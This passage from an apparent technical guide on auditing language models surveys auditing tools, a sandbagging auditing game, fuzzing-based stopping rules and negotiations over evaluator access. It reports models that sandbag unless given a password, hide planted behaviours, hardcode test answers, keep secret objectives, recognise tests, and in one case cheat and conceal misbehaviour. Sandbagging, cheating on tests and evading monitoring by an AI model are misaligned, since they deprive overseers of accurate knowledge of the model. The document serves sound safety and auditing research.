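The auxiliary model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent could give it a hint about what to try. At the Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, 100 prompts of 100 tokens each, with replies of at most 128 tokens each, would cost only about 30 cents, if the API accepted the prompts.

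Raw continuation with an auxiliary model succeeded 58.0% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely with the kind of text the models had learned from. On models that had learned from documents, it succeeded 86.6% of the time after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. The overall average implies a rate of only about 31% on models that had learned from conversations. Raw continuation suits the first group because it gets a model to write documents, the same kind of text that taught it the behaviour.

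The success of white-box tools also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. The table gives the average change in success rate across five tools, compared with plain chat.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Milder training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 6.7 points better | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | less than 1 point of difference | 3.8 points worse |

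One tool, "honesty steering", accounts for much of the white-box tools' low success rate. It adds a vector to the activations that is meant to make the model more honest, and agents using it succeeded only 22.3% of the time. Overall, the other four white-box tools did roughly three points better than plain chat.

The differences were much larger on individual behaviours. One model became sceptical whenever a conversation turned to specific AI legislation, and plain chat revealed this in one of 16 runs. The count rose to eight with a sparse autoencoder and to 14 with an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Prefill and raw continuation with an auxiliary model each reached 15.

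No white-box tool uncovered another behaviour, in which the model praised work by Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. When the auxiliary model got it to write users' messages, it kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. The agent investigated this pattern and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model was leaking its training data, as the backdoored models did when they wrote out their own triggers.

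### Finding evidence and using it

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They measured the gap by also showing each tool's output directly to a judge, and they found three causes.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw continuation without an auxiliary model, the agent never tried it. When agents had prefill, they often supplied an opening that the audited model would probably have written anyway. This explains why the same three techniques didn't help when the agent wrote the prompts but were the best available when another model wrote them.

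Some tools misled the agents. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they didn't have, which the agents wasted time investigating. Transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits, also misled them. Agents that read summaries of these transcripts questioned the target about a third as often as agents with plain chat, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri. Their overall success rate was 30.9%, lower than with plain chat. Petri's standard scenarios focus on sabotage, which few of the 14 behaviours involve.

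The last cause was poor interpretation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoding. Agents also misread text evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, and agents mistook this for flattery.

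Fuzzing largely avoids this gap because a crash needs little interpretation. An auditor comparing tools should measure how often an investigation reaches the right conclusion, since the number of suspicious outputs may not reflect this. The gap may also shrink with better agents than Haiku 4.5, which is a small model. Far stronger models are now available.

### The sandbagging game

Text-based methods did much worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, of which three were benign and two sandbagged, meaning that they did worse on some tests than they could. The sandbagging models showed their full ability only when the input contained a password, which let the researchers prove that the ability was there. The team trained these two models to look benign, and gave some of the benign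 ones odd habits that might look suspicious.

A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. The team therefore had more than API access from the start. In the next phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

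| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | benign | 95% | 95% |

The team got one model out of five right without training and two with it. Five models are too few for precise conclusions. Coin tosses would get at most one right 19% of the time, so the first result doesn't prove that the methods were worse than guessing, but they were clearly unreliable. The team was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

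Part of the problem was that the team had little trust in the white-box evidence. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tasks, more consistently than they did for any other model. But they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the team had no good way to tell these from deception, so it relied mostly on transcripts and prompting. In an earlier trial with simpler models, those methods had caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

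### Training as a detection method

The team exposed Cedar by fine-tuning it on a single correct answer to a question from the test, then running the test again. Cedar's scores rose sharply on the tasks where it had been sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this on hacking challenges. It had trained Oak only on other tasks, which didn't change Oak's hacking scores, and it wrongly cleared the model. After the game, the researchers found that training on one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 35 points.

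A rising score is weak evidence of sandbagging, because models that aren't sandbagging can also improve. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and a small reference model the team knew was benign gained 10 points on reasoning tasks. The size of the gain can also mislead, since Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training mainly to remove sandbagging. An auditor who only needs to know what a model can do may not have to decide whether it was sandbagging.

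This form of training doesn't require seeing the weights, so an auditor could in principle do it through a fine-tuning API. But it requires a correct demonstration, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models that sandbag for their own reasons may resist training better than models trained to sandbag unless given a password.

Other methods use training to make a model describe its own flaws. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model to give each a known behaviour. They then trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that made each copy report its behaviour when asked. When the adapter is attached to a new model from the same family, that model often reports its own behaviour too.

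On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The baselines here differ from those in the AuditBench results above, so the two sets of figures don't form a single ranking. The adapter also gave some sign of sandbagging in Cedar and Oak, which claimed to sandbag in 33.0% of replies, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't sandbag. A copy of the model with the hidden objective showed 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without it, but never mentioned the objective itself.

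An outside auditor would struggle to use this on a closed model, because it requires the weights and many fine-tuned copies. It also works less well on behaviours the original model had before anyone trained the adapter. For two AuditBench behaviours, the rate of correct reports fell from 22–26% to 8–10% in that case.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that used activations on ordinary multiple-choice questions to flag another sandbagging model. No one had to read the model's answers, but the auditor still has to include the right kind of question.

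### Why internal access did not help more

White-box tools may have produced weak results because the tools are immature, because the planted flaws are unlike real ones, or because searching through behaviour is a better way to find problems.

There is good evidence that the comparisons understate how useful internal access is. In AuditBench, the autoencoder, the activation oracle and a third white-box tool all read activations from the same 50 general prompts, while the best text tools could generate 100 new prompts at a time and follow the agent's hints. Cywiński and colleagues showed in their secret-word experiments that the choice of prompt can matter a lot to white-box tools, but nobody tested the white-box tools in AuditBench on the prompts the text tools generated. NeuronFuzz, which uses internal signals to choose each new input, did much better than text-only searches on the models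 that refuse most consistently, so reading activations only after the prompts are chosen may be the least effective way to use them.

Artificial flaws distort the comparison in both directions. Narrow training can leave obvious traces in a model's activations, which makes white-box tools look more effective than they are. Cywiński and colleagues reported in an early draft that these tools did unrealistically well at finding the secret word. They fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

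Training that damages a model's general ability can also make white-box tools look worse. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 models from an earlier study with a less damaging method. The logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into tokens, tended to improve more on models that recovered more of their general ability. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise reports that results depend strongly on the training method, although it covers only harmless quirks in very small models.

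Some planted flaws also show only weakly in a model's replies, and no auditor could be expected to do well on those models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 of the smaller AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Only seven passed, and the fine-tuning method that the paper tests worked on all seven.

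Tests on behaviours that nobody planted are therefore the most informative, but there are few of them. The largest is reported in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). A model searched replies to tens of thousands of prompts, most from real users, for anything unexpected, and an agent then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

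They then showed another model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier audits of fine-tuned models. The tools usually detected both the feature in the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes making such tools useful to agents as an open challenge.

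This experiment is limited by its design because the model making the predictions could read activations but not change them. Allowing changes would have come close to running the edit itself. The model also had to predict the cause of a known behaviour, whereas an auditor usually has to discover an unknown behaviour. The experiment still shows a practical advantage of testing through text. An auditor can check whether a word matters by removing it and reading 30 new replies. A full investigation of this kind cost $1 to $2.

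Behavioural search probably has a real advantage for failures that appear in a model's replies. The results on censored models and on naturally occurring behaviours both support this, and artificial flaws can't explain either result. The size of the lead on AuditBench is less trustworthy, because the number and variety of prompts differed along with the type of access. For a model that has learned to produce innocent-looking replies, the sandbagging game suggests that text is the wrong place to look, and that training the model is more promising than reading its output or its activations.

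### Black-box tools that a public API may refuse

The researchers call most of the successful text methods black-box because they return only text. But most of these methods need more access than many public APIs provide. Those APIs accept only complete messages, each marked as coming from the user or the operator, and always return the assistant's reply.

| Method | What the API has to allow | Where it worked well |
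|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | ordinary chat | censored models |
| Prefill | an unfinished reply for the model to continue | hidden instruction, user's gender, AuditBench |
| User-persona sampling | the model writing the user's message | hidden instruction, user's gender, AuditBench |
| Raw continuation | text without chat markers | censored models, AuditBench models trained on documents |
| Training on one demonstration | fine-tuning | sandbagging |

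Sheshadri and colleagues describe only plain chat as similar to what most APIs offer, and Cywiński and colleagues call writing the user's turn a non-standard form of access. The relevant figure for an auditor with an ordinary customer account is therefore the 35.5% for plain chat, not the 58.0%.

That auditor may still do better than 35.5%. In AuditBench, the large gains came only when an auxiliary model wrote the prompts, and AuditBench did not test this with ordinary chat messages. Any customer could run that test, which would show how much of the improvement came from the unusual requests and how much from more varied prompts.

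## Deciding when to stop and what a clean result shows

How long an auditor should run a search depends on how much the next batch of queries is likely to find and how much a result without failures would prove. Software testers have ways to estimate both.

### Why each further bug costs more

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, ran two coverage-guided fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Each time they doubled the number of machines, the fuzzers found about the same number of additional bugs. If each doubling finds one more bug, a tester who wants ten more bugs in the same time needs about 1,000 times as many machines.

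Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by dividing the discovery times recorded in ordinary runs, so a bug found after six hours on one machine counted as found after three hours on two. Their other main result, that twice the machines find the same bugs in half the time, follows directly from this assumption. The finding that new bugs require exponentially more machines also depends on how quickly discoveries became rarer in the real runs. The calculation ignores the work of coordinating many machines, so a real campaign would need more of them than it predicts.

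Their explanation starts with a bug that each input has a chance p of triggering. The bug will almost certainly stay hidden while the number of inputs, n, is far below 1/p, and will almost certainly have appeared once n is far above 1/p. Suppose a program has three bugs with p between 1/1,000 and 1/2,000, three between 1/2,000 and 1/4,000, and so on. Each doubling of n then finds about three more. When Böhme and Falk simulated 1,000 bugs with this kind of spread, the number found rose by a steady amount with each doubling, as in their experiments.

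The law depends on that spread. If only one bug remained, doubling the machines would roughly double the chance of finding it, until the chance was well above half. The study covers only ordinary programs, so it's an open question whether language model failures are spread the same way.

An auditor can check this in the audit's log. Suppose the auditor found four new kinds of failure between the 5,000th and 10,000th query. If the law holds, they will find about four more each time the total number of queries doubles. The table assumes a cent per query.

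| Doubling | Cost of the extra queries | Cost per new kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 20,000 queries | $100 | $25 |
| 20,000 to 40,000 | $200 | $50 |
| 40,000 to 80,000 | $400 | $100 |
| 640,000 to 1.28 million | $6,400 | $1,600 |

The auditor can stop when finding the next kind of failure would cost more than it is worth, or when spending the money on a different method would find more. In software, stopping early can miss very little. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) cites a stopping rule that ends 24-hour fuzzing runs 6 to 12 hours early and misses fewer than 0.5 bugs on average.

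### Searching with less compute than others

A developer that has sent ten million queries is about ten doublings ahead of an auditor who can send only 10,000. If the auditor draws on the same prompts and uses the same judge, nearly every failure the audit finds will be one the developer could have found much earlier. The audit is still useful if the developer ignored those failures, but it will reveal few new ones.

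Rather than running more queries, the auditor will usually gain more by searching differently, for example with prompts in other languages, a judge that looks for other failures, or deeper access. A change that makes some failure 1,000 times more likely per query helps find that failure about as much as doubling the query budget ten times. Security researchers whom Böhme and Falk consulted similarly argued that better feedback and input generation can reduce the resources fuzzing needs by orders of magnitude.

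An attacker may in turn have more compute than the developer. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google fuzzes its software on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five bugs that 25,000 machines had missed, and fixes them. An attacker with 250 million machines would then find about five more. For an attacker with five million machines, the law gives

$$5 \times \frac{\log 2}{\log 100} \approx 0.75 \text{ bugs}$$

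They put this attacker's chance of finding a bug at about 15% or less. That seems too low, because the law gives 15% if a hundredfold increase finds one bug instead of five.

A clean result offers little reassurance about attackers who can search much harder than the auditor did. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits its estimate of residual risk to attackers who have similar or fewer resources than the auditor and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. It also recommends that security certificates state the conditions under which their guarantees hold.

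### The rule of three

Suppose an auditor sends n independent queries, drawn in the same way as real users' requests, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the failure rate were above 3/n, at least 95% of such audits would have seen a failure, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it is lower. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which is where Hamlet and Taylor's figure of 4.6 million tests comes from.

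The limits look much less reassuring for a model that answers 100 million requests a day.

| Clean queries | Cost at a cent each | Failure rate is below | Failures a day this still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | $100 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | $10,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | $3 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than these upper limits, or even zero. The limits assume that the judge catches every failure. If it misses a fifth of them, every limit rises by a quarter.

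The queries must also be independent. If an auditor sends 100 prompts 100 times each, a failure that always occurs on some prompts and never on others has only 100 chances to appear in the 10,000 queries. For such failures, the limit is about 3% instead of 0.03%.

### The chance of a new kind of failure

Most audits find something, and the auditor then wants to know what the search missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they catch insects in a forest and must estimate how many species they haven't seen. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing. Each test input corresponds to a caught insect, and its species is whatever the tester records about it, such as the path it took through the program.

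The main estimate uses only the species that have turned up exactly once. If there are f₁ of these after n inputs, the chance that the next input shows a new species is approximately

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

The reason is that any of the n inputs could have come last. The last input would have shown a new species only if no other input belonged to that species, and this is true of exactly f₁ of the n inputs.

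Suppose an audit of 10,000 queries found 12 kinds of failure that appeared only once. The chance that the next query triggers a new kind is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%, so the auditor can expect one after about 830 more queries. If real requests resemble the test queries, 100 million of them would include about 120,000 failures of kinds the audit never saw.

Böhme illustrates the method with a week-long AFL run on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images.

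| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |

AFL found no crashes. A crash would have counted as a new species, so the chance that the next input causes a crash can't be higher than the chance that it produces any new species. The tester can therefore estimate residual risk even though nothing has failed, and can stop once the estimate falls below a level chosen in advance.

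Böhme's approach is harder to apply to a language model. If the auditor counts only failures as species, a clean audit has f₁ = 0 and the estimated risk is zero, which is too optimistic. The rule of three is safer there. To use Böhme's estimate, the auditor would have to sort all the replies into species, including the harmless ones, and the result would depend heavily on how they were sorted. If every wording is its own species, almost every reply is unique and the estimate is close to 100%. If the only species are "refused" and "answered", the estimate soon drops to zero. A fuzzer can classify runs by the path they take through the program, but an auditor has to invent a classification and should report it along with the result.

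### When the inputs are not a random sample of real use

Both estimates assume that every query is an independent draw from the same pool. A guided search breaks this assumption because it uses earlier results to choose later inputs. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo run, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements, and the forecast for the 15-minute mark was 71.7%. Actual coverage was 83.3%, which Böhme attributes to AFL's adaptive search.

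The estimated number of paths was unstable too. The figures after 12 hours imply a total of about 6,400, and those after 24 hours imply about 5,200, fewer than the 5,392 AFL had found by the end of the week. Böhme found that the estimates generally became more accurate as the runs continued, but a day of fuzzing can mean over 100 million inputs. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues note in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) that predicting when a fuzzer will stop finding new code can take millions of runs. They also cite an experiment in which coverage was still growing after a week.

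With a language model, the error can easily make an audit look better than it was. A search that keeps rewriting its most successful prompts will trigger each failure many times. Soon every kind of failure it has found has appeared at least twice, and the estimated chance of finding a new kind is zero, even if the search never left its first topic. Similarly, if the model refuses 10,000 slightly different versions of one request, that is closer to one test than to 10,000.

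An auditor can avoid this by separating the search from the estimate. The auditor uses part of the budget for a guided search, which is better at finding failures, and the rest for a fresh random sample of realistic requests. The formulas are applied only to that sample.

Even a random sample may not match real use. If no type of request is more than k times as common in real use as in the test, the failure rate in real use is at most k times the rate in the test, and the rule of three becomes

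$$p_{\text{use}} < \frac{3k}{n}$$

With k = 20, 10,000 clean queries allow a failure rate of up to 0.6%, or 600,000 failures at 100 million requests a day. If users send a type of request that the test left out, no finite k exists, so the clean result sets no limit on the failure rate. Attackers make the mismatch worse because they repeat whatever works. The formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing and in use, which may not hold if it can distinguish test queries from real ones.

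Clean results also go out of date when the developer changes the model. Kato and colleagues cite a study in which 77% of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz found were recent additions to the code. In their own simulation, they concentrated extra fuzzing on days when changes to a program looked risky. They needed about 92 extra fuzzing sessions per vulnerability, compared with 172 under a simple rule that did not use risk predictions. An auditor could likewise save part of the budget for the days after a model update.

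### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Random sampling becomes too expensive for failures that occur once in many millions of requests, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate their rate without seeing one. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the prompts that come closest to failing. They measure the elicitation probability of each test prompt and look at how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases. If Q(n) is the level that one prompt in n exceeds, they find that for large n it roughly follows

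$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the test.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in prompts. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, it will be about 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce a failure about 1.7% of the time, although the worst prompt in the test of 1,000 did so only about once in 10,000 replies.

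Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ten.

Most of these tests used token probabilities to measure how likely a model was to give one particular harmful reply. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku needed only the text of the model's replies. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each prompt and counted how many contained harmful information. An auditor could do the same with 1,000 prompts for about $1,000. But if a prompt elicits harmful information far less than 1% of the time, 100 replies will usually contain no examples of it, so the method works only if at least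 some prompts elicit harmful replies fairly often.

Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test, but a forecast from 10,000 queries to 100 million requests a day would span four. They also assumed that the test prompts and the real ones came from the same source.

Later work suggests that this assumption matters a great deal. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply to each. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. Having another model reword the requests in ordinary ways, without trying to get past the safeguards, often changed the estimated failure rate by several orders of magnitude, in one case from five in a trillion to 0.15%.

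The researchers could still predict risk across many requests. They used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst failure rates among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But both groups came from the same source, and the estimates required the model's weights. The researchers left a version that needs only prefill and token probabilities to future work.

### Estimating from the model's internals

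Wu and Hilton tested extrapolation methods that estimate how often a small model ranks a chosen rare token first, without finding an input that makes it do so. Each method in their study could run the model 65,536 times, and they checked the estimates against 4.3 billion random samples.

Their best extrapolation method records the model's final activations on random inputs and splits each input's activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs. It then combines every first part with every second part. This produces 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations from 65,536 inputs, and the estimate is the share of those sets that would give the chosen token the highest probability.

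Searching for real inputs did better, but Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because a search fails completely when it can't find an example. They imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. A method like this might one day show that a model has a hidden failure even if nobody can find the input that triggers it.

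The weakness is that two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Parulekar and Liu found that the extrapolation method tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs. Their own method scored better overall when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the extrapolation method scored better when they penalised underestimates heavily. An auditor deciding whether a model is safe to release may prefer the estimate that errs on the high side.

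Even the better estimates are rough. Yang and colleagues altered the weights of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to make rare outputs common, and used 128 samples per estimate. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of their estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is precise enough to distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in a million, but not from one in 100 million.

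*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates a network's average output from its weights, without using any samples. But it works on simple, untrained networks, so it is far from being a method for auditing a chatbot.

### What a proof would add

All these methods leave some chance of failure, but a proof can rule out failure for every input. Godefroid's example program fails when x + 3 equals 13. If its developer adds a line that rejects any x above 9, x + 3 can never exceed 12. This proves, without running the program, that none of the 4.3 billion possible inputs can cause the failure.

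Proofs about real software have often been slow to write. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Automated tools called verifiers can give the same kind of guarantee. Böhme explains that if a verifier finishes without finding a counterexample, no input triggers the flaws it checked for, whereas a fuzzer that finds nothing may have missed a flaw.

A proof covers only the stated property under the stated conditions. For example, a proof that a program never makes a memory error might hold only if the program runs as a single thread and its input stays below a set size. Böhme mentions a 2017 theft of $31 million from the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Experts had proved that the protocol was secure, but the thief exploited a mistake in the code that implemented it.

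Nothing comparable appears to exist for large language models. One obstacle is that a property like "never gives dangerous advice" lacks the exact meaning of "never reads past the end of a block of memory". Wu and Hilton suggest making such a property exact by defining a failure as whatever a second model labels as one. A proof would then have to cover both models, and it would be no more reliable than the second model's judgement. The other obstacle is size, because almost every weight in a language model can affect every reply, whereas a proof about a program can often cover only the few lines that matter.

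Developers can, however, prove things about the ordinary software around a model. If an agent can delete files only through a tool that first asks a person for permission, a proof that the tool always asks holds no matter what the model writes, so developers can limit what the model does without predicting what it will try. An outside auditor would need the tool's source code to check the proof, but not the model's weights.

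## Choosing and negotiating access as an external auditor

An auditor who wants more than text replies usually has to ask the company for more access, and needs a reason for each request. Casper and colleagues listed such reasons in 2024, when outside audits of the leading models relied mainly on inputs and outputs, and concluded that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Later experiments support some of their arguments better than others.

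### The case against relying on text

A model accepts far too many inputs to test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests therefore miss failures that the usual test sets don't cover, such as backdoors. Their argument remains convincing, since no API budget would cover trying every possible trigger of even three arbitrary tokens.

Their next argument is that text access doesn't separate the model from the software around it. If a chatbot refuses a request, an outsider can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the reply. This is a real problem, but auditors don't need the weights to solve it. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it API access to both the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards.

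Black-box results can also mislead. A model might pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the flaw. Auditors can keep their tests secret, but that won't help if the model can tell it is being tested. METR raises a related worry about GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour fairly overtly. This somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But a later model that showed less misbehaviour might only have learned to evade the monitoring, and METR says a traditional pre-release test can't rule this out.

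Casper and colleagues' claim that black-box methods are unreliable at explaining a model's decisions now looks like the weakest argument for white-box access. On the naturally occurring behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues studied, editing the prompt revealed causes that white-box tools mostly missed. Such edits show which words matter, although not how the model uses them.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, code and the developer's own test results. With these, auditors can trace a problem to its source and design tests that the developer hasn't already run.

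### Objections and proposed answers

Companies' most serious objection is that someone might steal the weights. Casper and colleagues propose keeping the model on the company's servers while auditors run their analyses through a controlled interface, or having auditors work in a secure room. An interface can still leak the model's final layer to someone who collects enough token probabilities. A company can limit this by capping the number of queries that return those probabilities.

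Companies also worry about trade secrets. Casper and colleagues point to legal safeguards that other industries already use for audits. Evaluators can take their own precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, and only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, which they refer to by a codename.

Deep access takes staff time on both sides. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's recent work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

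Some companies deny that auditors need this access. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling the EU in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated. For language models, the claim has some support because text-based tools led on AuditBench, but those tools did poorly in the sandbagging game, which is evidence against it. Because white-box tools are still immature, auditors have good reason to ask for the access needed to run one particular test rather than for everything at once.

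### What an ordinary account provides

Public APIs differ in ways that affect the choice of method. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wanted to compare fine-tuning with prefill on the same model but couldn't, because Anthropic's API allowed prefilled replies but not fine-tuning, and OpenAI's had the opposite restriction. Those details date from 2025 and can change with each new model, so an auditor should send a test request for every feature before settling on a plan.

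Their experiment shows how much a fine-tuning API can help an auditor. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which the model answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then says truthfully whether the answer was right. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models long tasks, with a second objective in the system prompt and an instruction to keep it confidential. When asked afterwards, the original model always denied having a second objective. The fine-tuned model admitted it almost every time, with false confessions in at most 1% of cases, and revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. Putting an invented confession into the earlier conversation, which needs only ordinary chat access, revealed none of the details.

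The secret came from the prompt, so the result may not hold for objectives a model acquired in training. But the method costs little, and an outside auditor can run it without anyone's help wherever the API offers fine-tuning.

Most of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues checked didn't return token probabilities. Outside evaluators have generally had to negotiate for access to a model's raw reasoning, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Rate limits are a smaller obstacle, because a million queries take about 28 hours at ten queries per second.

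An auditor should also get written permission before testing safeguards. A provider that sees thousands of suspicious requests may treat them as abuse and close the account.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly received a model shortly before its release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British government institutes, and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the release candidates. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and see the raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

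Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late, because a model can do damage inside the company long before release. It also argues that much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which auditors can't learn about by querying the model, and that some models recognise tests.

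In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations. The table draws on OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

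| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | selected models and training versions, training data, monitoring records |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | versions of the model from that run, transcripts, monitoring records |
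| Transluce | how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | a handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts |
| Goodfire | problems that show up in a model's internals during training | the internals, through Goodfire's own tools |

Only Goodfire's work centres on activations and similar internals. The others mainly get more models, transcripts and documents, which fits the evidence that training data and realistic records can matter as much as white-box tools.

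Critics say these terms fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. By December, Apollo was warning that the limits might prevent it from answering its main questions, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

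These arrangements are voluntary, but in the EU access has some legal backing. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can request access to the model through an API or to its source code. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Neither the Act nor the Code gives every outside auditor a right to see a model's internals.

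### Who controls publication

Deeper access usually comes with limits on what the auditor can publish.

| Arrangement | What the company can hold back | What the evaluator can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | conclusions about risk that depend on non-public information | anything that depends only on public information |
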